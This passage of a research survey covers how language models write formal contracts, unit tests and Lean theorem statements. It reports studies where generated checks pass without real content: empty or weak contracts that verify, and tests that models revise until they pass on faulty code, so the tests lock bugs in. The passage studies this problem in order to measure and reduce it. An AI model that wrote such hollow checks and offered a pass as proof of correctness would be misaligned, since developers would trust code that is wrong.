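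They then ran hidden tests on Rust programs in which every part had verified under this rule. On one benchmark 124 of 1,080 programs failed, and on another 229 of 1,545 (about 15%) did. Faulty translation from Dafny or errors in the tests could account for some of these failures. They also checked the contracts directly. On the harder benchmark, 1,316 programs had verified and passed the hidden tests, but only 535 of them (41%) also passed both a check on the precondition and a check that runs the postcondition on right and wrong outputs.

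### Four scores for one contract

Counting missing postconditions is easy. It is harder to say how much a contract requires when it has some content, like the one for `changeCase`, the Java method that swaps the case of letters and leaves other characters alone:

```java
//@ requires c >= 'A' && c <= 'z';
//@ ensures (c >= 'a' && c <= 'z') ==> (\result >= 'A' && \result <= 'Z');
public char changeCase(char c)
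```

Misu and colleagues built Spec-Harness, which scores the precondition and the postcondition separately, each for correctness and for completeness. An example test could use five inputs, "a", "Q", "[", "+" and "~", each with two wrong outputs made by moving the correct output up or down by one character.

| Score | What it measures | `changeCase` on the five inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition correctness | share of valid inputs accepted | 3 of 5 ("+" and "~" fail) |
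| Precondition completeness | share of invalid inputs rejected | none to test, since the method handles every character |
| Postcondition correctness | share of right outputs accepted | 5 of 5 |
| Postcondition completeness | share of wrong outputs rejected | 1 of 10 |

The postcondition rejects only one wrong output, "@" for "a", because "@" is not a capital letter. It accepts "B" for "a" and any output for the other four inputs.

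The low scores show where the two opposite repairs are needed. The precondition can simply go, and the postcondition has to say what happens to every character:

```java
//@ ensures ('a' <= c && c <= 'z') ==> \result == (char)(c - 'a' + 'A');
//@ ensures ('A' <= c && c <= 'Z') ==> \result == (char)(c - 'A' + 'a');
//@ ensures (c < 'A' || ('Z' < c && c < 'a') || 'z' < c) ==> \result == c;
```

To test a case, Spec-Harness replaces the method's body with the chosen input and output, then has OpenJML try to prove that the condition holds for these values and, separately, that it doesn't. If neither proof succeeds, the case doesn't count. This avoids the ambiguity that Yang and colleagues ran into with Rocq, where a failed proof could mean a bad specification or a weak prover.

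### Why one mutation score is not enough

*Can LLMs Reason About Program Semantics?* (Le-Cong, Le and Murray, 2025) presents a simpler measure with FormalBench. The completeness rate is the share of a program's mutants that no longer verify against the contract. The `changeCase` contract scores 0.36, and 0.39 after one of the two repairs.

A correct repair can have this little effect when a second clause leaves out the same case. For example, a mutant that turns "~" into "?" verifies because the precondition excludes "~". If a model deletes the precondition, the mutant still verifies because the postcondition doesn't cover "~" either. A model guided by this score would have little reason to keep the change, and a score of 0.36 doesn't show which clause is at fault.

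The completeness rate is good at ranking contracts. On 55 contracts that people had rated for completeness, Misu and colleagues found that it had a correlation of 0.72 with the ratings, compared with 0.45 for their own postcondition score. But only 27% of the mutants counted as caught had violated the postcondition. Another 32% were timeouts, and the rest were other verification failures in the altered code.

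The completeness rate also covers only contracts that verify, so a poor model can have a very high rate. In Le-Cong and colleagues' results, CodeLlama-34B had a completeness rate of 100%, but only 0.1% of its contracts for 700 programs verified, or about one program. When the prompt included examples, 5.3% verified and the completeness rate fell to 60.3%.

### What the accepted contracts require

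Misu and colleagues call a contract adequate if its postcondition accepts at least three-quarters of the right outputs and rejects at least three-quarters of the wrong ones, among the cases that OpenJML could decide. Of the verified contracts, 65.2% met the first condition, 40.1% met the second, and 35.6% met both. Contracts with no postcondition or with altered code, 25.7% of the total, automatically score zero. Slightly fewer than half of the rest were adequate.

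Houdini, a classical tool that long predates language models, had the highest verification rates of all, 94% on SpecGenBench and 67% on FormalBench, but its adequacy rates were only 2% and 0%. Houdini fills in templates to get a large set of candidate conditions, then removes those that the verifier refutes. The verifier assumes preconditions and so never refutes them, which lets them accumulate until they contradict each other. In 90.7% of Houdini's verified contracts that had a postcondition, the precondition rejected every valid input. Daikon, the other classical tool, summarises the runs it has observed. For a method that returns an absolute value, its typical postcondition is that if the input is one of three observed numbers, the result is one of three observed results.

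The 35.6% is approximate. Two people rated 100 of the contracts, and Spec-Harness matched the human judgement of adequacy on 67. Scores can be too low because OpenJML's arithmetic ignores overflow and rounding, and because the harness can't represent a method that changes an array in place. They can be too high for methods with only a few possible results, because altered outputs may not expose a postcondition that just lists all of those results. The harness also ignores what a contract says about exceptions and about data that should stay unchanged. None of this affects the count of missing postconditions, which needs no scoring.

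### Giving the scores to coding agents

Verification can reward a generator for writing empty contracts, so newer systems add a check after the proof. *SpecAgent* (2026) uses an agent to look for incomplete postconditions, overly restrictive preconditions and trivial contracts, and *From Natural Language to Verified C* rejects contracts that keep no real content from the requirement.

Misu and colleagues tested whether their scores would work as such a signal. They gave three coding agents 120 methods from each benchmark and up to ten tool calls per method. Claude Code ran with Claude Sonnet 4.6, while Codex and the team's own agent, VeriAct, ran with GPT-6.1 Sol. In one condition the agents could run only the verifier, and in the other they could also request the four scores, computed on one set of tests. The final scoring used a different set that no agent saw.

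| Agent | Benchmark | Adequate and verified, without scores | Adequate and verified, with scores | Verified, without scores | Verified, with scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | SpecGenBench | 52% | 62% | 86% | 74% |
| Codex | SpecGenBench | 60% | 75% | 88% | 88% |
| VeriAct | SpecGenBench | 57% | 63% | 90% | 88% |
| Claude Code | FormalBench | 23% | 28% | 68% | 45% |
| Codex | FormalBench | 25% | 41% | 74% | 69% |
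| VeriAct | FormalBench | 25% | 28% | 87% | 68% |

Adequacy rose in all six comparisons, but only Codex's two gains and Claude Code's gain on SpecGenBench were statistically significant. Each agent ran once per method, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Codex's preconditions improved too, although its instructions set a target only for the postcondition.

The verification rate fell in five of the six. Stronger postconditions are harder to prove, and in 37 cases Claude Code submitted a contract that met the adequacy target but didn't verify. The lower rate is arguably worth accepting, since a verifier reports a failed proof but accepts an empty contract.

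The scores come from inputs paired with the outputs of programs known to be correct. For new code, someone would have to supply the correct outputs, and the feedback would be only as good as those examples.

### Contracts that allow several answers

Scores based on tests and mutants are estimates. Silva and colleagues wanted evidence that anyone could recheck, so they used a narrower definition that doesn't depend on what the specification's author meant. They call a specification strong if it allows exactly one output for every valid input, and weak if it allows more than one for some input.

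Their tool shows that a specification is weak by finding a second implementation that also verifies, together with an input on which the two give different results. One method in their collection computes how many rungs someone must add to a ladder so that no step is longer than a given distance. The method's only postcondition is `ensures result >= 0`. The tool replaced the body with `result := 0`, and Dafny accepted it. For a ladder with one rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original returns 462 and the replacement returns 0.

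To show that a specification is strong, the tool writes a small program that calls the method twice on the same input, then uses Dafny to try to prove that the results are equal. Dafny verifies a call using only the method's contract, not its body, so the proof can succeed only if the contract allows just one result for each input.

Silva and colleagues applied this to 3,910 verified methods from two Dafny benchmarks and found that 3,323 (85%) had weak specifications. Not all of these are mistakes. If a task asks for any path through a maze, a faithful specification should allow several. A specification can also be strong but require the wrong answer. The comparison with the benchmarks' existing labels is more telling. In one benchmark, among files with a single method, 70.2% of the specifications labelled strong were weak. In the other, the tool's results differed from 20 of the 218 labels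 that people had assigned by hand, and in 19 of those cases a weak specification had been labelled strong.

People write weak specifications as well. *MutDafny* (Amaral, 2025) ran mutation tests on 794 real-world Dafny programs, examined some of the surviving mutants by hand and found five weak specifications, about one per 241 lines of code. Silva and colleagues also describe IronFleet, a verified distributed system whose specification didn't require it to carry out each request exactly once. When researchers switched off the code that removes duplicate requests, the system still verified.

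### Whole functions left out

The Java and Dafny benchmarks consist mostly of single methods. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) used 500 real bug reports and feature requests from open-source Python projects, where a fix often involves several functions. Claude Opus 4.8 had to write a specification for each and an implementation that verified against it. Three model auditors then looked for faults in the specifications, running trial implementations through the verifier. Averaged over three verifiers, 56% of the specifications passed the audit.

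The faults differed from those in the Java study. Only about 4% of the specifications allowed a wrong implementation of a function they covered, and about 3% had an overly strict precondition. But 42.5% covered too little of the required behaviour, usually because they left out functions that the fix needed. An implementation could satisfy every condition in such a specification and still not resolve the issue. Scoring only the conditions present, as Spec-Harness does, wouldn't reveal this gap. The auditors are also language models, so their verdicts are weaker evidence than a counterexample that anyone can run.

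Ma and colleagues also tested whether writing a specification first helped the model fix the code. Without a specification, the model resolved 85.0% of the issues. When it wrote its own and verified against it, it resolved between 83.8% and 85.6%, depending on the verifier. Given a correct specification, it resolved an average of 95.1%. Part of that gain came from information about which functions to change, but the specification raised the rate by 6.9 percentage points more than that information alone.

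### When the proof is the hard part

In some settings models have the opposite problem and seldom produce a contract that the verifier accepts. VeriFast is a verifier for programs that handle memory directly, such as C programs with linked lists. Its proofs must account for which parts of memory a function may use, and the programmer must guide them with many small annotations. One function that adds an item to the end of a list has 16 lines of C and needs 34 lines of these annotations.

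In *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast*, Fan, Tran and colleagues (2026) gave three models 303 C functions, each in three versions. One version described the intended behaviour in English, and the other two already had a formal contract. Only 31.4% of the 2,727 outputs verified. The team repaired 354 of the failures by hand and recorded 1,652 errors. Just 6% were logic errors, and the rest were mistakes in syntax or types, or missing steps that VeriFast needed, mostly to do with memory.

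The contract was weaker than the intended behaviour in only 4% of outputs, and equivalent or stronger in 92%. But two-thirds of the inputs included a contract that the model could copy. Of the 116 weaker contracts, 114 came from the English descriptions, where about one in eight outputs was too weak. The raters often disagreed about how to classify those outputs because the English was ambiguous.

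Keeping the intended behaviour may be a weak standard if the original contract requires little. The list function's contract requires only that the input and the result are both lists without loops. It includes no condition on the new item, so a function that freed the whole list and returned an empty one would satisfy it.

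## Experiments that show the model faulty code

Most programs in the Java and Dafny benchmarks are correct, so a contract that requires too little rarely accepts a faulty program. Because contracts and tests are needed to catch faulty programs, several groups have given models such programs, without saying that they were faulty, and asked for a contract or a test. If the model also gets a description of what the code should do, the code contradicts it, and the model may follow either. In some cases the model gets no description.

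### Contracts for programs that may be wrong

Wang and colleagues built a benchmark from 500 problems in CodeContests, a collection of programming-contest tasks with solutions people had submitted. It has 500 correct C programs and 903 incorrect ones, which run without crashing but give wrong answers. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v4-pro each received the problem statement and one program, and wrote a contract for Frama-C to check.

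For a correct program, a faithful contract should verify. Across the three models, 18.5% of the contracts did. When the models saw only the code, the figure rose to 22.7%, so the problem statement seemed to get in the way. One problem asks for the number of cells in a diamond that gains a layer at each step, and the program returns `2*n*(n-1)+1`. Without the statement, GPT-5.5 wrote this postcondition:

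```c
ensures \result == 2*n*(n-1)+1;
```

Frama-C proves the copied postcondition at once because it repeats the program's only line. When GPT-5.5 was given the statement, it defined the diamond layer by layer, as the statement does, and Frama-C couldn't prove that the program's formula gives the same numbers. The copied postcondition is correct only because the program is correct. If the programmer had left out the `+1`, it would have been missing from the copy too, and Frama-C would have proved the copy just as easily.

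For an incorrect program, a faithful contract should fail verification. But a contract can also fail because it is wrong in some other way or too hard to prove. To separate these cases, Wang and colleagues ran each program on up to 40 tests with the contract switched on as a run-time check, giving priority to tests that the program gets wrong. They recorded how often the contract rejected wrong answers and how often it rejected right ones, and sorted the contracts into five classes:

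| Class | Frama-C's verdict on the faulty program | What the class is meant to contain |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | fails | contracts that describe the requirement and expose the bug |
| Wrong | fails | contracts that don't match the requirement |
| Misled | passes | contracts that describe what the faulty program does |
| Weak | passes | contracts too loose to expose the bug |
| Other | fails or passes | contracts that the tests couldn't settle |

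These are the results for the 903 incorrect programs:

| | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-v4-pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts with valid syntax | 727 | 490 | 513 |
| Correct | 235 | 222 | 219 |
| Wrong | 156 | 103 | 109 |
| Misled | 27 | 48 | 36 |
| Weak | 6 | 35 | 33 |
| Other | 303 | 82 | 116 |

The models wrote a contract classed as correct for only 24% to 26% of the incorrect programs. GPT-5.5 wrote many more valid contracts than the other two models, but hardly any more that were correct.

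The misled and weak contracts do the most damage, because they lead Frama-C to approve wrong programs. They made up 33 of GPT-5.5's 727 valid contracts (4.5%), 83 of GPT-5.4-mini's 490 (17%) and 69 of DeepSeek's 513 (13%). How strongly a pass suggests that a program is correct also depends on how often correct programs pass. With GPT-5.5, 25.2% of the correct programs passed and 3.7% of the incorrect ones did, so a pass was fairly good evidence of correctness. With GPT-5.4-mini, the figures were 14.6% and 9.2%. If half the programs checked are wrong, about one pass in eight would go to a wrong program with GPT-5.5, and more than one in three with GPT-5.4-mini.

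The difficulty of proof may be limiting the number of false passes. Frama-C could prove very little about programs with nested loops, whether correct or incorrect, and it verified none of GPT-5.5's 207 valid contracts for incorrect programs of this kind. It verified 29 of GPT-5.4-mini's 67 valid contracts for incorrect programs with no loops or branches. Better provers might therefore verify more bad contracts.

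The five classes are also less precise than their names suggest. A contract counts as "correct" if verification fails and the contract rejects more than 40% of the wrong answers in the tests. It may reject any number of right answers, so some contracts in this class may be too strong. The division between "misled" and "weak" is doubtful too. Once Frama-C has proved that a program meets its contract, a run-time check should reject little except inputs that break the precondition. A contract that exactly restated the faulty program would accept every wrong answer in the tests, so it would count as "weak" under the published criteria. The total of 33 for GPT-5.5 is therefore more reliable than the split into 27 and 6.

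Wang and colleagues compared the automatic classes with human judgements on 50 contracts per model and found moderate agreement. In each sample, the human analysis also found more misled contracts than weak ones. The samples can't be used to estimate overall rates, because 19 of the 50 contracts from GPT-5.5 were misled, compared with 27 of all 727.

Other choices probably make the models look worse than they are. Wang and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning mode. They also left 42% of GPT-5.5's valid contracts unclassified, often because the contracts used helper definitions that the run-time checker couldn't handle. Some of the unclassified contracts may be faithful.

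HoarePrompt, an informal method, distinguished correct programs from incorrect ones better than verification did. A model describes in English what the program does at each step, then judges whether the program meets the requirement. On 557 of the programs, HoarePrompt with GPT-5.5 approved 87.5% of the correct ones and 6.4% of the incorrect ones. It approved over three times as many of the correct programs as verification did, but it produces no proof.

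### Repairing a contract against the wrong program

Revising a contract until it verifies is especially risky on faulty code, where a failed proof may be the right outcome.

Wang and colleagues designed a workflow called RULER to avoid this. The model first works out the precondition and postcondition from the problem statement alone. It then receives the program and writes the full contract, which it can revise in up to three rounds using Frama-C's report. A model judge decides when to stop and can accept a contract that doesn't verify.

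Writing the conditions first made little difference by itself. An attempt on a correct program counted as a success if it verified, and an attempt on an incorrect program counted if it was classed as correct. Across the three models, successes fell from 277 to 248 of 1,500 on correct programs and rose from 676 to 680 of 2,709 on incorrect ones. The rounds of revision then raised the totals to 364 and 799.

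Revision helped every model on correct programs. On incorrect ones, it helped GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek, but GPT-5.5 fell from 256 successes to 251. Its share of correct contracts peaked after the first round, which suggests that the judge sometimes sent back contracts that were already right. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models still had trouble telling whether a contract matched the requirement or only the code.

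In their experiment, the models always see the incorrect program when they write a contract for it, so the results can't show how many errors came from the code and how many the models would have made anyway. Experiments on unit tests do compare results with and without the faulty code.

### Actual and expected behaviour

Test generators had this problem long before language models. EvoSuite, a widely used tool for Java, runs the code and writes assertions that match what it observes. These assertions describe what the program does, which may differ from what the developer intended. They are useful for regression testing, which checks whether a later change breaks something that works, but they can't expose a mistake already in the logic.

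Language models might do better because they can also learn from names and comments. Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024), in *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, tested this on 24 Java repositories. They showed four models, all now old, a correct assertion next to either the correct method or a mutant of it, and asked whether the assertion was right. When given the whole class and its comments, DeepSeek V3 accepted 55% of the assertions next to correct code but only 39% next to mutants. GPT-4o-mini accepted 60% and 47%. In another experiment, replacing the names of tests and variables with labels such as `test0` and `var1` cut GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by up to 15 percentage points, so the models did use the hints in names.

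### Tests written after the code

People often ask a model for a program and then ask the same model to test it. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) studied what happens when the program is wrong. The study used Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini.

Konstantinou and colleagues took the faulty programs from the models' own solutions. Each model wrote ten solutions to every task in three collections of Python exercises, and the researchers kept those that ran but gave wrong answers. They dropped any that failed more than half of the reference tests, since those bugs were too easy to find. If several solutions to a task remained, they chose the one that failed the fewest tests.

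The model then wrote tests in a new session, from the task description, the faulty code or both. If a test didn't run, the model could repair it but was never asked to make it pass. A fault counted as detected if at least one test failed on the faulty program and passed on the reference program.

Every model detected the most faults when it was given only the description. Adding the code lowered the detection rate by 9 to 18 percentage points, depending on the model, and by 13 on average. Also removing the description lowered it by only about 2 points more, so the description seems to have had little influence on the tests once the models had the code.

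Konstantinou and colleagues also simulated an ordinary chat in which the faulty program appeared as the model's own earlier answer, followed by a request for tests. The models detected about 14% of the faults in this setup, compared with about 25% when they wrote the tests independently of the code.

Three common prompting techniques didn't remove the effect of showing the models faulty code. The models summarised the code first, reasoned step by step before writing the tests, or checked their tests afterwards with a series of questions. When the prompt included the code, all three techniques did worse than a plain request with only the description.

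The assertions probably explain the difference. The number of tests doesn't, because Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests when it checked its own work and 4,374 from the description alone, yet the smaller set caught more faults. Neither does line coverage, the share of the program's lines that the tests run, which was above 95% in nearly every condition. Konstantinou and colleagues counted how often a test used an input on which the faulty and reference programs gave different results, whether or not the assertion was right. In many cases, tests written from the description used such inputs less often than the others but detected more faults. The models that had seen the code were reaching the bug and then writing the wrong expected value.

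On one of the three collections, the researchers used reworded tasks that contained less information. Tests generated from these vaguer descriptions alone still caught 11 to 14 percentage points more faults than tests generated from the original description plus the code.

Even so, tests written independently of the code missed about three-quarters of the faults. The selection favoured bugs that are hard to find. The same model had also written the faulty program from the same description, so it may have misunderstood the task both times. Writing the tests in a new session doesn't rule this out.

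### Real bugs and reconstructed descriptions

Much existing code has no good description. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) gave models code without a description. They used 318 Java methods with real bugs from Defects4J, the collection that Endres and colleagues had used for postconditions. Eleven models wrote tests for the faulty version of each method and, separately, for the repaired version. Two of the models did this both with and without reasoning. The tests did not have to pass.

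Zhao and colleagues call a test misguided if it passes on the faulty version and fails on the repaired one, and effective if it does the reverse. One bug was in a method that compares two pieces of text. The method should treat "abc" as equal to the same three letters stored in a different kind of text object, but the faulty version doesn't. A model that saw the faulty version wrote a test asserting that the two are not equal.

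Zhao and colleagues use a stricter definition than *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation* (2024). By their account, that paper's metric counted every test that passes on faulty code as a sign that the code had misled the model. They found that 94% of such tests also pass on the repaired code, since a buggy method usually gives the right answer for most inputs.

They then looked for ways to reduce the number of misguided tests. In some conditions the model first wrote a docstring, a comment that describes what a method should do, and then wrote tests from that. These are the average numbers of tests per model, out of roughly 3,500 to 4,600 in most conditions:

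| What the model saw when it wrote the tests | Misguided tests | Effective tests |
|---|---|---|
| The repaired method | 16 | 304 |
| The faulty method | 138 | 104 |
| The faulty method, with instructions to look for bugs first | 174 | 138 |
| The faulty method and its docstring | 146 | 122 |
| The docstring alone | 113 | 187 |
| The docstring alone, written after a search for bugs | 87 | 230 |
| Neither the method nor a docstring | 64 | 95 |

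Models wrote about two-thirds fewer effective tests when they saw the faulty method. A docstring helped a good deal when it replaced the code, but very little when the code was still shown. Telling the model to look for bugs also worked much better when it then had to write the tests without the code. When it could still see the code, this instruction led to more misguided tests than a plain request did.

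A description based on faulty code can still help to find the fault if the model works out what the code should do. Zhao and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 198 of the 318 docstrings it wrote after searching for bugs. It presumably relied on the method's name, the surrounding code and general knowledge of how such methods work. The models may also have seen some of the repairs in training, because Defects4J has been public for years. Another 48 docstrings preserved the bug, and these accounted for more than half of the methods with misguided tests.

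The models that wrote the most effective tests for repaired code also tended to write the most misguided tests for faulty code. The correlation was 0.90 for the numbers of tests and 0.72 for their shares. Presumably, a model that follows code closely does so whether or not the code is faulty. This gives little reason to expect the problem to disappear as models improve, although all the models in the experiment date from 2025 or earlier.

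### Regression tests that protect a fault

A bad test can also outlast the change it was written for. In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) followed tests through the later history of three Python projects: SciPy (scientific computing), Qiskit (quantum computing) and pandas (data analysis). They used 145 pull requests, which are sets of changes that developers propose, review and merge into a project.

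The researchers planted faults in the merged code with small edits, such as swapping a comparison or changing a constant. Of the 60,780 resulting mutants, they kept those that the project's own tests missed but a model could write a test to detect. Claude Haiku 4.5 then received the code from before the pull request and the faulty code from after it, and wrote a test for the changed lines. It had up to six turns to make the test pass on the faulty code.

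Charoosaei and colleagues ran each test on the faulty code and on the original:

| Result | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforces the fault: passes only on the faulty code | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Reveals the fault: passes only on the original code | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Passes on both | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Fails on both | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

In one SciPy example, the planted fault reversed a check for a missing optimizer, so calling the function with its default settings raised an error. The generated test asserted that this call should raise an error. A developer who later fixed the function would see the test fail and might think the fix had broken something.

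The rates varied a lot between pull requests, and SciPy's figure could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 26%. But in all three projects, 3.5 to 6.5 times as many tests enforced the fault as revealed it.

Part of this imbalance comes from the rule for accepting tests. Regression-test generators commonly keep a test only if it passes on the code that the model was shown, so they discard any test that reveals a fault in that code. Charoosaei and colleagues found revealing tests only because they also kept the ones that were still failing after six turns. Of the tests that the usual rule would keep, 21% enforced the fault in SciPy, 11% in Qiskit and 29% in pandas, and none revealed it.

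The rule may also turn good tests into bad ones. If a model writes a test with the right expected value, the test fails on the faulty code and the model has to revise it. Charoosaei and colleagues didn't run a version without the rule, so they can't tell how often this happened. In the experiment on real Java bugs, which had no such rule, misguided tests outnumbered effective ones by only about 1.3 to 1. The two experiments used different languages, models and faults, but the comparison suggests that the rule accounts for a good part of the imbalance, but not all of it.

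Execution feedback of this kind is common. Chu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation*, reviewed 178 publications and found that this feedback helps make tests run, but how much it helps produce correct oracles varies.

Charoosaei and colleagues next followed 2,480 pairs of a fault and a test that enforced it through as many as 49 later pull requests, planting the fault again in each new version. At the end, between 83% and 91% of the tests still enforced their fault. In nearly all the other cases, developers had rewritten the code that contained the fault. The high figures are to be expected, because a fixed expected value doesn't change on its own and no developer could step in during the simulation. But they do show that ordinary changes to a project rarely expose a bad test.

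Charoosaei and colleagues also simulated faults building up, in what they describe as a deliberately adverse stress test. They planted up to 24 faults in the same codebase, each with a test that enforced it. At the end, 83% to 92% of the faults still had a working test that protected them. The projects' own tests caught at least 30% of the faults in SciPy, 14% in Qiskit and 21% in pandas. The true figures could be as high as 57%, 34% and 41%, because some of those tests failed only when all the faults were present, and the researchers couldn't trace those failures to a particular fault. The rates are low partly because the projects' tests had already missed every selected fault once.

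### What planted faults can stand for

Charoosaei and colleagues noticed that many of the revealing tests caught obvious, unrealistic mutants, so the share of tests that reveal real faults may be even lower.

*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) examined how well catching mutants predicts catching real bugs, using over 100,000 generated tests for the same 318 Java methods. When models wrote tests from the repaired code, the models whose tests caught more mutants also tended to catch more real bugs, with a correlation of 0.86 across 13 model settings. The correlation was weak among different sets of tests from a single model. Mutants are therefore useful for comparing models in regression testing, where the code is assumed to be correct.

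This measure isn't available for tests written from faulty code, because mutation testing starts from tests that pass on the current code, which excludes any test that exposes the bug. Coverage had almost no relation to whether the tests found the bug. A team that monitors only coverage and pass rates could therefore accumulate misguided tests without noticing.

Charoosaei and colleagues used mutants differently, showing them to the model as faulty code. The correlation of 0.86 doesn't directly support that use. Better support comes from the experiments with contest submissions, models' own mistakes and historical Java bugs, where some checks in every experiment described the faulty behaviour.

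### Where generated tests remain useful

These results count against having a model write a check while it can see code that may be wrong, then taking a pass as evidence that the code is right. Coding agents that test their own programs often work this way. Repair rounds, step-by-step reasoning and instructions to look for bugs did not reliably fix the problem while the model could still see the code.

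The results are not evidence against writing tests from a description before the code exists, or in a session that never sees it. But this approach needs a good description. In the study by Endres and colleagues, GPT-4 caught fewer of the Java bugs when it saw only comments than when it also saw the faulty method. The code can also supply names and types that a check needs in order to compile.

These experiments also aren't evidence against generating regression tests for code there is good reason to trust, for instance just after a bug fix. *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026) reports that model-generated regression tests detected 20 of 29 real Python bugs, while general-purpose tests written by people detected 5. The comparison is small, and it favours the model because the human tests weren't aimed at those bugs.

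Tools could also show developers the failing tests instead of discarding or rewriting them, as Charoosaei and colleagues recommend. Developers would then have to sort through the failures, because only 11% to 14% of the failing tests in their data revealed the planted fault, and the rest failed on the original code too. Writing tests from a docstring might reduce that work. In the Java experiment, about 15% of the failing tests that compiled were effective when the model had seen the faulty method, compared with about 22% when it had worked from a docstring written after a search for bugs.

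## Human and machine audits of theorem statements in Lean

In the experiments on code, researchers could run a reference program to find the right result. Theorem statements usually have no such program, so checking whether one matches a textbook or paper requires reading both. Studies of Lean statements therefore rely on human reviewers, model judges, or proofs that two formal statements are equivalent.

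### What Lean checks in a statement

Every expression in Lean has a type, such as natural number or real number. A statement compiles if Lean recognises every name in it and every part has a type that fits its place. The author can write `sorry` instead of a proof, and Lean will still accept the statement, with a warning. Compiling therefore shows only that a statement is well formed. Both of these compile, and both are false:

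```lean
theorem add_back (a b : ℕ) : a - b + b = a := by sorry
theorem self_ratio (x : ℝ) : x / x = 1 := by sorry
```

In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers (ℕ) stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0 and 3 − 5 + 5 is 5, not 3. `add_back` would be true if it used the integers (ℤ) instead. The same convention can also make a false claim true. For example, `a - b ≥ 0` fails for some integers but holds for all natural numbers.

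The other statement, `self_ratio`, lacks the hypothesis that x is not zero. A mathematician might not notice, because 0/0 is undefined in ordinary mathematics and nobody would apply the rule there. Lean defines division by zero as 0, so the statement also covers x = 0, where it is false.

### Grading 227 textbook statements

Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, measured how often a Lean translation of a mathematical statement compiles but differs in meaning from the original. They asked models to translate 227 statements from four open textbooks on algebra, topology, real analysis and complex analysis, without proving them. The books contain no Lean code, and one statement can have several faithful translations, so there was no reference version to compare with.

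Instead, two model judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, graded each translation that compiled from 0 to 10. The study accepts a translation only if it compiles and both judges give it at least 9. Zhang and colleagues then compared this rule with human judgement in three audits:

| Translations audited | Reviewers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 70 accepted translations by a GPT-5.2 agent, from a random sample | one expert | 67 faithful |
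| All 67 translations by the same agent that compiled but were rejected | three, who didn't see the judges' grades | 54 unfaithful, 13 faithful |
| 59 translations by Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic | three, who didn't see the judges' grades | majority agreed with the rule on 54 |

The rule seldom accepted a translation that people thought unfaithful, but about a fifth of the agent's rejected translations were faithful by majority vote. The rule is therefore cautious, and some of the difference between "compiled" and "accepted" comes from the judges' mistakes.

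The human verdicts aren't fully reliable either. Of the agent's 67 rejected translations, one reviewer considered 22 faithful, another 18 and the strictest 8. Of the 44 accepted Aristotle translations that all three reviewers scored, they unanimously approved only 32. Later checks in Lean showed that a majority of the reviewers had approved at least three unfaithful translations. One of these, about an infinite series, used Mathlib's `HasSum`, which for real numbers implies absolute convergence, although the textbook didn't assume this. Both judges and two of the three reviewers had missed the discrepancy.

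The GPT-5.2 agent could get a draft from a specialised translation model, search for definitions, and run Lean and read its error messages. It produced translations that compiled for 198 of the 227 textbook statements (87.2%), and the rule accepted 131 of these (57.7% of all statements). People confirmed that 54 of the 67 rejected translations had the wrong meaning, which is 23.8% of all statements.

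### A condition that is always true

One confirmed error comes from a topology textbook. A complex function g with domain Z has a logarithm if there is an analytic function G with g(z) = e^(G(z)) for every z in Z. The book asks for a proof that an analytic g has a logarithm exactly when g is never zero and takes every loop in Z to a loop that can shrink to a point without crossing zero.

The agent wrote the condition on loops roughly like this:

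```lean
∀ x : Z, ∀ γ : Path x x,
  ∃ γ₀ : Path (g x) (g x), Path.Homotopic γ₀ (Path.refl _)
```

The code requires that for every loop γ in Z, some loop γ₀ that starts and ends at g(x) can shrink to a point. γ₀ should be the image of γ under g, but nothing in the code connects the two. γ₀ can always be the loop that stays at g(x), which is already a point, so the condition holds for every function.

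The Lean statement now means that g has a logarithm exactly when it is never zero, which is false. Let Z be the complex numbers except 0 and let g(z) = z. This g is never zero on Z, but it maps a circle around 0 to itself, and that circle can't shrink to a point without crossing 0. The textbook's condition fails, and g has no logarithm on Z, although the Lean version implies that it has one. In specification terms, the Lean version is too strong, and nobody could prove it.

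The code has two faults, and either alone makes the condition empty. It doesn't connect γ₀ to γ, and it allows loops to shrink anywhere in the complex plane, including across 0. Every loop in the whole plane can shrink to a point, so connecting γ₀ to γ would not have been enough.

Both judges gave this translation 4 out of 10, and the reviewers gave it 5, 4 and 3. Scores varied more on other translations. The claim in one exercise is that a nonempty set of real matrices, closed under products and inverses, contains the identity matrix. Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets every condition in the Lean version but doesn't contain the identity. Gemini gave the translation 10 and GPT-5.2 gave it 6, while the reviewers gave it 10, 5 and 2. The Lean looks like a word-for-word translation of the exercise, so a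 reader has to know Mathlib's convention to see the error.

### What compiler feedback adds

To find out which tools helped, Zhang and colleagues ran the agent with every combination of its three tools. These are four of the eight settings:

| Tools | Compiled | Accepted | Compiled but rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 45 | 9 |
| Compiler feedback | 203 | 127 | 76 |
| Compiler feedback and search | 189 | 132 | 57 |
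| Feedback, search and drafts | 198 | 131 | 67 |

Compiler feedback made by far the largest difference. Averaged over the other settings, it raised the share of statements that compiled by 49.3 percentage points and the share that the judges accepted by 27.2 points. The other 22.1 points, nearly half of the gain in compilation, were translations that compiled but failed the judges' test.

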